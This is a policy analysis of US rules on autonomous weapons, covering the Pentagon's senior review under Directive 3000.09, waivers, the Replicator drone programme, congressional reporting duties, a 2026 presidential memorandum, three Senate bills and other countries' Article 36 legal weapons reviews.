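Michael Horowitz gave a similar answer at the Nexus 22 security symposium, while the Pentagon was preparing to rewrite the directive. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, he confirmed that no component had yet triggered the full review. By his account, there were no full reviews in the directive's first decade, but this does not rule out waivers.

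An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer on the policy, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said that no weapon was "known to have gone through" the review, since the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. The March 2026 edition drops that sentence and says instead that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing lethal autonomous weapons or already has them. This change is weak evidence that reviews have taken place, because the Congressional Research Service may just have decided that it could no longer tell.

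After the Pentagon issued its new directive on 25 January 2023, officials stopped answering "none" when asked about reviews. On 30 January, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. Horowitz gave reporters the same answer that summer, and a spokesperson repeated it in September, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

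An unnamed senior expert on autonomy and AI told the site at a conference in August 2023 that the department had started the process, that the subject was "not unclassified", and that the rigour of the new text was "being put into practice". This is the best public evidence that a review has begun. However, the expert may have meant either that senior officials were examining a weapon or only that the working group had begun to answer questions from components.

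DefenseScoop asked whether the Pentagon had assessed any autonomous weapons, and whether it was official policy not to say. A Pentagon spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason. In November 2023, a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Associated Press, 2023). Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied its autonomous weapons directive.

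The Pentagon's standard reply is that it cannot discuss the review of "any particular weapon system". That is a reason not to name a weapon, but it does not explain why the department withholds the total number of reviews.

No official has said how long a review takes. Horowitz, writing after he left the government, says that reviewers use "a simple checklist" based on existing rules, and that following the directive does not unduly burden a military service (Horowitz, 2025). CSIS had thought the process far more demanding. Even a rough figure for the time between a request and a decision would help settle this disagreement.

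### Replicator

Replicator was a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years, mainly to deter China. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it on 28 August 2023, seven months after she had approved the new directive. It is a good test case because it combined weapons, autonomy and a tight deadline.

Not every Replicator system would have needed senior review, because the directive does not require it for unarmed or semi-autonomous drones. Hicks said the systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

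The fullest official comment came in February 2024 from Aditi Kumar, a deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology and coordinated Replicator. DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* (2024) reports that her team was working closely with the policy office on how the directive applied. Planners were still refining how commanders would use the systems while engineers built the autonomy those plans assumed. If the directive applied, Kumar said, her team would bring in the policy staff and "accelerate that review process". She did not say that any system had entered review, or how much time the department could save.

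Hicks and her former speechwriter later published an insiders' history of the programme, *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). It describes the programme's funding, committees and dealings with Congress in detail, but the main text does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the senior review. The omission does not rule out a review, since the Pentagon cleared the article before publication and the subject may have been classified.

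Replicator and the review process overlapped closely. Admiral Christopher Grady, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ran Replicator's steering group with Hicks. Horowitz, whose office received the requests for review, advised on whether the technology was ready, and Hicks and Sherman call his input "especially influential". If a Replicator weapon went to senior review, Grady, as one of the three signatories, had to judge a weapon he had helped to push forward. The overlap could also have shortened the review, because he would already have known the weapon well.

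Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023. The Pentagon announced a few of them in May 2024, naming only one, and the first deliveries followed within weeks. She approved a second group that summer, and the Pentagon gave some details in November. A former Defense Innovation Unit officer said "hundreds" of systems had reached the forces by the time he left in June 2025, with thousands more on contract.

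Some of those deliveries may have been for training or experiments. The public record does not show whether any Replicator system entered operational use in a form that needed senior review. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the work had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command.

### What Congress has asked to be told

Congress has used the annual defence act three times to require that the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses receive information about the directive. The Congressional Research Service summarises the first requirement. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* set out the other two.

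| Duty | Deadline | What the committees must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes to the directive (2024 act, section 251) | Within 30 days | A description of the change and the reasons for it |
| Report on approval and deployment (2025 act, section 1066) | 31 December 2025, then every year until the duty ends on 31 December 2029 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, exempted by waiver, not approved, or still have under review, with dates for approvals and waivers |
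| Notice of waivers (2026 act, section 1061) | Within 30 days of each waiver | The reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last |

The annual report is the most useful of these for judging the reviews, because it would show whether officials ever reject a weapon. The first report has to cover all earlier periods that the defence secretary considers relevant, so it could establish what happened between 2012 and 2025. The 2026 act also widened the report to include legal reviews, so the committees should now learn if lawyers reject a weapon before it reaches the senior officials.

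The wording leaves some gaps. The first list covers weapons approved "for use", which may leave out a weapon that has passed only the review before development. The report covers only lethal weapons, but an autonomous weapon that used non-lethal force against people would also need senior review. Officials do not have to explain a refusal.

The reports do not have to include a review's start date either. The committees could estimate some durations by comparing reports. If a weapon is listed as under review in the report of 31 December 2025 and the next report gives an approval date of 1 June 2026, the review took at least five months. But a weapon that enters and leaves review between two reports would never be listed as pending, so this method would miss the quickest decisions.

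There is no public sign that the Pentagon delivered the first annual report. The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated almost three months after the deadline, describes the reporting requirement but does not mention a report. The committees may still have received one. Section 1066 requires the report to be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, but does not require the Pentagon or the committees to publish it. The second report is due on 31 December 2026.

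No waiver notice appears to be public either. The Pentagon may have issued no waivers since the duty to report them began, or it may have sent notices that the committees have not published.

Individual members of Congress have also asked questions. In a letter of 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego gave the defence secretary two weeks to reply. Gallego had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, before the deadline.

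### Why campaigners want openness and officials want secrecy

In February 2023, *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, concluded from the little available evidence that the Pentagon had apparently never used the review. That month, the clinic and Human Rights Watch urged the United States to make its reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. They argued that transparency would build trust, make the policy easier to monitor, and promote accountability.

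The two groups did not think openness would be enough, and also called for national law and an international treaty to ban some autonomous weapons. The treaty has since become the more urgent demand. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards and calls on other governments to act. It does not repeat the request for transparent reviews.

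The Pentagon has not published a full explanation for its silence about the reviews. Its reasons for keeping details of Replicator secret are better documented, and some of them would also apply to the reviews. Hicks and Sherman say that China and Russia try hard to steal information about new American weapons. The Replicator team wanted China to know the programme's general aim and timetable, because that might deter an attack, but not which systems American forces would have or how they would use them.

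China showed interest in Replicator within days of its launch, when state television broadcast a programme about it that featured a hologram of Hicks. The Pentagon held back companies' names until it had checked their defences against hacking, since it expected attacks on any firm it named. Congress agreed to give only an approximate total for the first group's funding, because the individual budget lines would have shown what kinds of system the Pentagon was buying.

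These are good reasons to protect a weapon's name, design and planned use. A review file would be at least as sensitive, because it might record that a drone fails in snow or loses its way under a certain kind of jamming. Even an approval date could help an enemy who could match it to a known programme.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for totals, and Replicator is an example. The Pentagon eventually disclosed that the programme would cost about $1 billion over two years and that more than 30 of the more than 500 companies considered had won contracts, but most of the systems stayed secret. The two authors concede that giving the overall cost earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. Officials also disagreed about secrecy, since the Defense Innovation Unit had wanted to announce more systems than the department did.

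The Pentagon also loses by staying silent. Horowitz argues that the reviews can give troops more confidence in autonomous weapons, and that the directive offers other countries a model. Both effects would be stronger if people outside the process could see that the department uses the directive.

### What the Pentagon could publish

A short annual statement would be enough to answer most of the basic questions. To use invented figures, it might show that components submitted nine weapons in a year, and that officials approved five, refused one, sent one back for more tests and had not yet decided on two. It could also give the median time to a decision, such as 80 days. An enemy could not learn from these figures what any of the weapons can do or how to defeat them.

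The statement should give separate figures for the reviews before development and before fielding, because a refusal at the first stage stops a project that is still mostly a plan, while a refusal at the second may stop a finished weapon after years of work by the department. It should also count waivers and the requests that components withdrew. Without the number of withdrawals, a year with no refusals could mean either that officials approve everything or that the working group had persuaded components to fix or drop their weakest proposals.

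The main difficulty with publishing figures is that the numbers are small. If the department reported one approval in the year it unveiled one new attack drone, readers could guess which weapon officials had approved. The department could deal with this by publishing the figures a year late, combining two or three years, or giving a range such as "one to four". It would have to withhold median review times until there were enough cases to hide any one of them.

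The Pentagon could conveniently include these figures in its annual report to Congress, with totals in the unclassified part and sensitive names in the classified annex. The committees could then release the unclassified part. Totals alone might not satisfy section 1066, which requires lists, but they would give the public far more information than it has now.

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, a bill from June 2026, would require the defence secretary to send the committees a summary of autonomous weapons twice a year. It would also require DOT&E to publish its standards for testing the AI in these weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and security. Outside engineers could use these standards to judge whether the tests are demanding enough, which they cannot do from a count of approvals. Releasing the standards is riskier than releasing a count,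 because a detailed benchmark for resisting decoys could reveal to an enemy which decoys the testers had not tried. The bill allows for this risk by requiring unclassified standards only "to the maximum extent practicable".

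## Can the review be waived, rewritten or fixed in law?

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for a weapon that American forces need urgently. Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, four officials may request a waiver: the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same four sign the approvals in ordinary reviews. An Army general or regional commander who wants a waiver must persuade one of them to request it.

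The Department of Defense's waiver rule is one sentence long. It allows a waiver "in cases of urgent military need" but does not define urgency or list the evidence the deputy secretary should see. It also sets no time limit and does not require officials to review the weapon once the emergency is over.

Suppose an enemy armoured column is about to cross an ally's border, and the Army has 500 of its tank-hunting munitions in storage, awaiting the review required before fielding. The acquisition under secretary requests a waiver on Monday, the deputy secretary grants it on Tuesday, and crews are launching them by the weekend. Even if the war ends a month later, the Army could keep the munition in service for years under the same waiver.

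A waiver might also get around a refusal. Any one of the three officials in a review can normally stop a weapon by refusing to approve it. But the directive does not forbid requesting a waiver after that, so an official who favours the weapon could ask the deputy secretary for one. The directive's flow chart does not show this route.

### What a waiver leaves in place

According to Breaking Defense, both versions of the directive let the deputy secretary waive "most aspects of the review". The 2023 waiver can in fact cover the whole senior review. It does not cover duties set out elsewhere in the directive, so the Army would still have to test the munition in realistic conditions, arrange a legal review, train the crews and monitor the munition in service.

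The waiver removes the senior officials' check that the Army has done all this properly. If the Army cut its trials short because of the war, the three officials would not have to decide whether the remaining tests were enough. Under the directive, the working group has no role in waivers either, though its members may hear of a request because all four officials who can make one have staff on the group or work closely with the Joint Staff.

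The deputy secretary, who decides whether a drone can skip the review, is also closer to the drone programmes than in 2023, because the Department of War's new portfolio manager for unmanned systems reports directly to that office. The deputy secretary may understand the forces' needs better, but is less detached when deciding whether to grant a favoured programme a waiver.

Congress has added one outside check by requiring notice within 30 days of each waiver. In AGORA's unofficial copy of the provision, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the requirement also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot end it by reissuing the policy. Officials must state how long they expect a waiver to last, but the law does not bind them to that estimate.

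### A contract dispute over "lawful" use

A waiver exempts one weapon from the review, but rewriting the directive can change the rules for all of them. The Pentagon's power to rewrite its own rules became a public issue in early 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, which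 had ruled differently by early April, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any similar model, in an autonomous weapon. The dispute was about possible future uses, and much depended on the meaning of "lawful". Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. A contract for all lawful purposes would therefore let the Pentagon use a model in any weapon that the law and its own directive allow. The Pentagon can change the directive, so a company that treats it as a safeguard is trusting the Pentagon not to weaken it.

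A limit in a contract is harder for the Pentagon to change alone, but it has drawbacks. Officials worried that Anthropic might object to particular uses and try to restrict them. Such a limit also covers only one supplier's models, and the Pentagon turned to other companies.

### The president orders a rewrite

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The secretary must also have the directive reviewed every year to keep up with changes in AI.

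The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policy. It also calls for measures to prevent companies from disabling or substantially changing a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Freedberg (2026) reported in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, both saw these passages as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

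The memorandum is much less specific about autonomous weapons. The new directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy, which directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test AI rigorously and make it reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials could cite this policy to justify either shortening the senior review or strengthening it. The memorandum does not mention the senior review, the waiver or the working group, so the secretary could keep, change or abolish any of them.

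Even the demand for controllable AI could lead to different rules. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". If this applied to every munition in flight, the tank-hunting munition would fail the test whenever jamming cut its radio link, which would make the rule stricter than the 2023 directive. If it applied to the munitions as a group, the Army could comply by studying the results of each attack and correcting the software before the next launch.

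The department already expects its offices to check their directives annually, so the yearly review is a smaller change than it seems. But if the directive were rewritten after each review, a weapon that took five years to develop could be subject to five sets of rules.

The memorandum also contains a better model for waivers than the directive does. It lets agencies keep working with a company whose contract they would otherwise have to end, but each exception lasts at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. The Pentagon could apply a similar limit to weapons. A waiver for the tank-hunting munition would then lapse after a year unless the munition had passed the senior review.

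### No public sign of a new directive

As of 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as pending. On 13 August, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still gave 25 January 2023 as the date of Directive 3000.09. News coverage up to 6 December contains no report of a reissue.

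This evidence is inconclusive, because the August list predates the deadline and the department may have finished a text without announcing it. The law requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but not to tell the public. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so part of the new policy on military AI may stay secret.

The 2023 rules on approvals, waivers and the working group still apply, unless an unannounced replacement exists. Outsiders can do little about a missed deadline, because the memorandum states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

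### The case for faster approval

In the memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It argues that America's competitors meanwhile kept developing autonomous technology and used it with little regard for human oversight. It expects AI to protect American troops and make operations more precise, which would reduce harm to civilians. On this view, slow approvals lead to deaths as well as a loss of military advantage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the forces' demand for AI is "surging".

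People responsible for defending bases against drones have a similar complaint. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The remark was about counter-drone work in general, not the senior review. Many supervised defences against drones do not need that review.

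Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated six months after officials write it. He wants the people revising it to consider what adversaries are about to use in battle. These are good reasons to revise the directive often, but not necessarily to have fewer checks.

The argument for speed is strongest when troops are under attack and a new weapon would protect them, but the waiver already covers urgent cases. The White House does not name any weapon that the senior review has delayed, and the Pentagon has not published how long reviews take. If testing is the real cause of delay, requiring fewer signatures would save little time. The memorandum has more promising ideas for that problem, including an AI test range and standard test methods, which could speed up approval without removing a check. Officials had 120 days to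 submit a plan for them.

Horowitz was fairly relaxed about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong interest in reliable weapons, since a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may hit their own troops, but their interest in protecting an ally's civilians is less direct.

### Senator Gallego's six questions

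Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth in a letter on 12 June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons or because of software that recommends targets (Gallego 2026). He also asked what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. Finally, he asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the Replicator drone work, has its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

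Gallego's two remaining questions concern enemies who might deliberately cause an accident. American forces depend on allies for bases and permission to fly through their airspace. If an American autonomous weapon killed an ally's civilians, the ally might withdraw that permission. An enemy could therefore gain a lot by tricking a hastily tested weapon into attacking the wrong people, for example with false signals. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and requested a copy of any assessment.

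This is a serious objection to judging a weapon only by its average failure rate. A fault that causes one accident in 10,000 launches may seem tolerable, but an enemy who discovers the fault can try to trigger it at the worst possible time and place. The letter does not show that the Pentagon planned to weaken its tests, and no draft of the new directive was public for Gallego to examine. He also did not ask about the working group or about waivers, which are the simplest way to field a weapon quickly.

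### Should Congress wait for the Pentagon?

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, was more positive about the memorandum. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published on 9 June, Nguyen argued that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements rather than a trade-off, and approved of making commanders and agency heads accountable for AI and building the government's own ability to test it.

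Nguyen thought the Anthropic dispute showed that the memorandum had left open whether the companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on military AI. Nguyen wanted Congress to set them, write the revised weapons rules into law "once issued", and pay for independent evaluation.

Waiting for the revised rules would let Congress draw on the Pentagon's latest technical advice. It would also let the Pentagon write the first draft of its own legal limits and decide when Congress could start. With no revised directive published, lawmakers who waited would still have nothing to write into law. Several senators had already introduced bills based partly on the 2023 text.

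### Three bills from June 2026

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both senior Democrats on defence policy, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 8 June. Senator Mark Kelly, with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, proposed the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Senator Adam Schiff's bill is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act.

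| Subject | 2023 directive | Coons and Reed | Kelly | Schiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Three senior officials at each stage | The research under secretary at both stages, who consults the Vice Chairman before fielding | DOT&E, before fielding only | The same three officials at each stage as in the directive |
| What they verify or certify | Human judgment, limits on attacks, safety, testing, AI principles and law | Much the same, without a separate condition on AI principles | "Ultimate human responsibility", and secure, safe and reliable operation | Much the same as the directive, with a named commander in control and more attention to civilians |
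| Waiver | The deputy secretary can waive the whole senior review | The research under secretary can waive the updated legal review | None | None |
| Reports by operators | No channel | No channel in the rules on review and testing | Operators can report concerns without fear of reprisal | Staff who develop, test or use military AI can report concerns, anonymously where appropriate |
| Working group | Yes, with ten seats | Yes, under a new name | None | None |

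Coons and Reed's bill would put the review into law but give fewer people the power to stop a weapon, because it leaves the decision to the research under secretary. That official already oversees the CDAO, and the Department of War has assigned the same official's office to provide administrative support to the new drone portfolio manager. The policy under secretary, who does not buy weapons, would lose any formal part in the decision. Schiff would keep the requirement for all three signatures.

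Kelly's choice of DOT&E is the most independent of the three, because that office does not develop or buy weapons. DOT&E would also have to arrange for a "red team" of testers to play the enemy and try to jam or deceive each weapon. But it lost many of its staff in 2025, and without more people it could delay weapons or test them too hastily. Kelly's bill also requires no review before development, so DOT&E might find a basic design flaw only after the Pentagon had spent years and a good deal of money on the weapon.

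### Waivers and exceptions in the bills

The Coons-Reed bill would nearly reverse the present waiver. It would keep the senior check but let the under secretary for research waive the updated legal review before fielding. The grounds for a waiver would be deployment in a "real-world conflict" or a "compelling national interest", and the second could cover almost anything.

The bill is also oddly worded on how long a waiver can last. The under secretary may waive the legal review "temporarily" and "for longer than one year", so one year is not the maximum. Other Pentagon rules would still call for legal reviews, but the department can change those rules itself.

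Coons and Reed's bill would limit each verification to three years, after which the weapon would need another. The limit would also apply to weapons that the directive had exempted, unless the bill exempts them too. If such a rule had covered the tank-hunting munition, its first approval could not have lasted indefinitely while the battlefield changed.

The workload could be heavy, because the bill covers AI capabilities as well as weapons. If all 378 of the department's known uses of AI needed verification every three years, the under secretary would need to complete about 126 verifications a year, or roughly one every two working days. The bill would also require a review before prototyping, which engineers can now start without senior approval. This requirement fits poorly with the bill's stated policy of using autonomy as much as practicable.

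Unlike the directive, the bill would exempt a supervised defence against sudden or overwhelming attacks wherever it was located, so a gun guarding an empty fuel depot would no longer need the senior review. The bill's testing rules would not cover exempt weapons, because they apply only to systems under its general policy. The directive requires rigorous tests for exempt weapons too, so the Pentagon would have to keep that rule in its own regulations.

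The Coons-Reed bill makes another exception for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to review such a weapon and find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The tank-hunting munition might need this exception, since its crew cannot monitor it when jamming cuts the link.

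Schiff's bill would close the loophole in the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons by exempting only those without the capability to act autonomously. A munition with a locked search function in its software would then need review. The bill would also require review of some defensive weapons that are now exempt, if they would fire over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

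His rule on lost communications is much harder to meet. An uncrewed weapon that lost its link could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. The tank-hunting munition therefore could not choose a tank while jammed, even inside an area that its commander had checked. This would protect people whom the munition might mistake for targets, but it would also let the enemy stop the attack simply by jamming the link. The ability to work without a radio link is one of the main military reasons for making such a munition autonomous.

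Kelly's and Schiff's bills contain no waiver, so the Pentagon could not use an emergency to avoid review permanently. But this could also leave officials with no lawful way to field a useful weapon quickly in a war. Schiff's bill is unclear about weapons already in service. It would require the secretary to stop "immediately" using any that do not comply, but also to send Congress a plan that includes the justification, if any, for continuing to use them. A short waiver followed by a compulsory review would handle such cases better than an open-ended waiver or none.

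### What operators could report

The Kelly bill would do the most to help operators report problems with a weapon. They could raise doubts about its reliability or controls without fear of reprisal. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of incidents, modelled where practicable on the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use to learn from near misses.

The record would include cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target but did not attack it. If the tank-hunting munition locked on to a lorry carrying steel pipes and an operator stopped the attack, the new procedures would require the crew to report it. Engineers could then look for the fault before anyone died. The Pentagon would have to share its findings across the department and brief Congress on trends at least twice a year. The working group's members could learn from the record, although Kelly's bill does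 not mention the group.

Schiff's bill would protect a wider range of people, including those who develop and assess military AI. An engineer who thought a test was too easy could raise the concern with oversight officials as well as with the manager who wanted the weapon. DOT&E would keep the incident record.

### A working group in law

Coons and Reed would create an "Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Working Group" with the present group's two main tasks of supporting senior reviewers and advising components on request. It would also "develop and issue safety standards", a power the present group lacks. The group could then set expectations before a weapon reached review, for example by requiring trials of tank-hunting software to include a certain range of civilian vehicles.

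The Pentagon could not abolish a group established by law just by reissuing a directive. But the bill's provisions on the group do not list its members. The secretary would write its charter and could leave out DOT&E or the General Counsel, both of which have seats under the 2023 directive. Congress could prevent this by copying the directive's membership list into the law, and could also add a specialist in civilian harm.

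The bill does less to settle what human judgment means. It defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" as two levels, based on the risk to life if a weapon fails. One is for weapons that pose little or no risk, and the other is for those that pose a moderate or high risk. The bill does not specify what a commander or operator must decide at either level, so reviewers would still have to work that out for each weapon.

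### The fiscal year 2027 defence act

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so these proposals have a better chance as part of it than as separate bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 act on 10 June 2026, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows that bill and takes substantial parts from Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions, although nearly all the senators who proposed rules on autonomous weapons that month were Democrats.

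The committee's text combines "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive with Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility". It includes an incident record and bans using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Like the 2023 directive, it is meant to make autonomous weapons easier to trust without prohibiting them.

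If the committee kept Coons and Reed's choice of reviewer, the decision would pass from three officials to one, and the Arms Control Association's description of the text as codifying the existing review would be too simple. Another weakness, which NOTUS points out, is that the text forbids planning attacks without appropriate human judgment but does not describe what that judgment would look like. Horowitz nevertheless saw an opportunity for Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force, so that a later defence secretary could not remove it by rewriting a directive.

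In mid-June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, and in July the provisions were still a committee draft. The Senate and the House of Representatives would have to agree on the wording before sending the bill to the president, and their negotiators could change or drop any of the rules on autonomous weapons.

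## How do legal weapons review bodies in other countries work?

The United States can waive, rewrite or abolish its senior review. The more than 170 states party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions have less freedom with legal weapons review, because Article 36 of that treaty requires it. This duty is narrower than the Pentagon's procedure because reviewers must decide only whether a weapon would be lawful, not whether it is efficient, affordable or wise to field.

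### What Article 36 requires

A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new means of warfare, such as equipment that contributes directly to attacks, and new methods, such as sending drones in swarms. The state may not field a weapon if every use would be illegal. If only some uses would be, the reviewers must identify them and set limits. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. Because the law forbids causing people unnecessary suffering, a reviewer should allow this weapon to attack only unoccupied structures and vehicles.

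Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every way soldiers might misuse it. They apply all the international law that binds their state, so two allies can reach different conclusions about the same weapon. The duty begins when a state starts to study a weapon, although an early review can be fairly light. A state that buys a finished weapon abroad must carry out its own review rather than simply rely on the manufacturer or the seller's government.

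Article 36 lets each state decide who carries out the reviews, whether a permanent committee, a temporary one or a single official. Buchan thinks even a commander in the field could review a weapon with a legal adviser's help, but doubts the two would know enough to judge complex AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, reads the article as implying a duty to set up internal procedures. According to its commentary, other parties to the protocol can ask about these procedures.

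The advocacy group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, pointed out that states do not have to show their reviews to others, and that no international body oversees the reviews or sets standards for them. According to a 2019 article that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. Some others may do so without publicising it, but it is hard to believe that 150 do.

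### Legal review in the United States

The United States is not a party to the protocol and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which can bind states without a treaty. It reviews weapons under its own policy, which dates from 1974, three years before the protocol. According to the Lieber Institute, these reviews now form part of the Pentagon's law of war programme under Directive 2311.01. Israel is also outside the protocol. It reviews weapons and praises the practice, but does not call it a customary duty.

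*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how nine countries arranged their legal weapons reviews, based on the governments' answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Pentagon has no single review body. The US Army, Navy and Air Force each had their own regulations. If the Army and the Navy wanted the same munition, each needed its own review, although their lawyers often shared opinions.

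An American reviewer asks whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether the law bans its whole class. The tank-hunting munition from earlier sections would probably have trouble only with the second question, if its software often confused tanks with other vehicles. But the Pentagon generally holds that targeting issues depend on the facts of each operation and usually do not determine whether the weapon itself is lawful. A munition that can reliably identify tanks in some settings could therefore pass review, leaving the commander to judge each launch.

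The lawyer can recommend training or rules for using the weapon, but cannot impose them alone. The records are classified.

### Committees, a steering group and military lawyers

Other countries' arrangements differ most in who takes part and whether the result is binding. Most of the details in the table come from Boulanin and Verbruggen and describe the position in 2017. The details for Australia come from an internal instruction of the Australian Department of Defence and its 2024 guide to legal reviews, which Buchan quotes.

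| Country | Founding instrument | Members | Point of entry | Force of the finding | Publication and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Delegation set up in 1974, now under a 2007 ordinance | Experts in law, arms technology, medicine and military affairs | Agencies must report all weapon projects | Not binding; the agency can appeal to the government | The public can request unclassified records |
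| Norway | Ministry directive of 2003 | Ministry lawyers, joint headquarters, staff college, logistics and research bodies | Questions from military units, or the committee's own initiative | Advisory, but carries significant weight | Annual report to the Chief of Defence |
| Netherlands | Commission set up by the minister in 1978, renewed in 2007 and updated in 2014 | Chief of Defence and the heads of law, policy, procurement and medicine, with a working group below them | Request from an armed service | The minister's decision binds the forces | Government staff who need to know |
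| Belgium | General order of 2002 | Two legal department staff, three military advisers and a doctor | Programme head must notify the ministry's legal department | Advisory, but usually followed | Staff who need to know |
| Germany | Steering group set up in 2015, under a service regulation of 2016 | Legal branch in the lead, with the ministry's other directorates | Request for review; directorates can bring in projects | Binding legal assessment unless overruled | Case by case, under German law |
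| United Kingdom | System set up on ratifying the protocol in 1998 | Army, navy and air force lawyers | All new weapons, and weapons modified for a different use | Formal written legal advice | Description of the process published in 2016 |
| Australia | Internal defence instruction | Defence Legal, the department's legal service | Staff must consult Defence Legal at every formal decision gate | Review compulsory before service; reviewers can attach considerations for use | Guide published in 2024 |

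Sweden's delegation is the most independent of these bodies. The government chooses its members, but the delegation is not part of the government and can question test results that look unscientific. It cannot stop a weapon. If a project fails the review, the delegation urges the agency to change the design or limit the weapon's use, but the agency may take the dispute to the government instead.

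The Norwegian committee can open an assessment without waiting for a request, which the Pentagon's working group has no stated power to do. When Norwegian officials send a purchase to the ministry for approval, they must show that somebody has assessed its legality, unless legality is clearly not at issue. The assessment should also cover problems with allies whose legal obligations differ from Norway's.

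Belgium's review commission usually decides unanimously. When it cannot, its advice to the Chief of Defence states the different opinions, and the head of the legal department adds a view. The 2023 American directive sets no rule for handling disagreement within the Pentagon's working group.

Germany's steering group, like the Pentagon's, draws its members from across the ministry, but lawyers run it and it can intervene during procurement. Its finding is not a decision to buy the weapon. Only a few cases can be decided on legal grounds alone, such as when a treaty bans the weapon outright, so most reviews produce criteria for the purchase or rules for later use.

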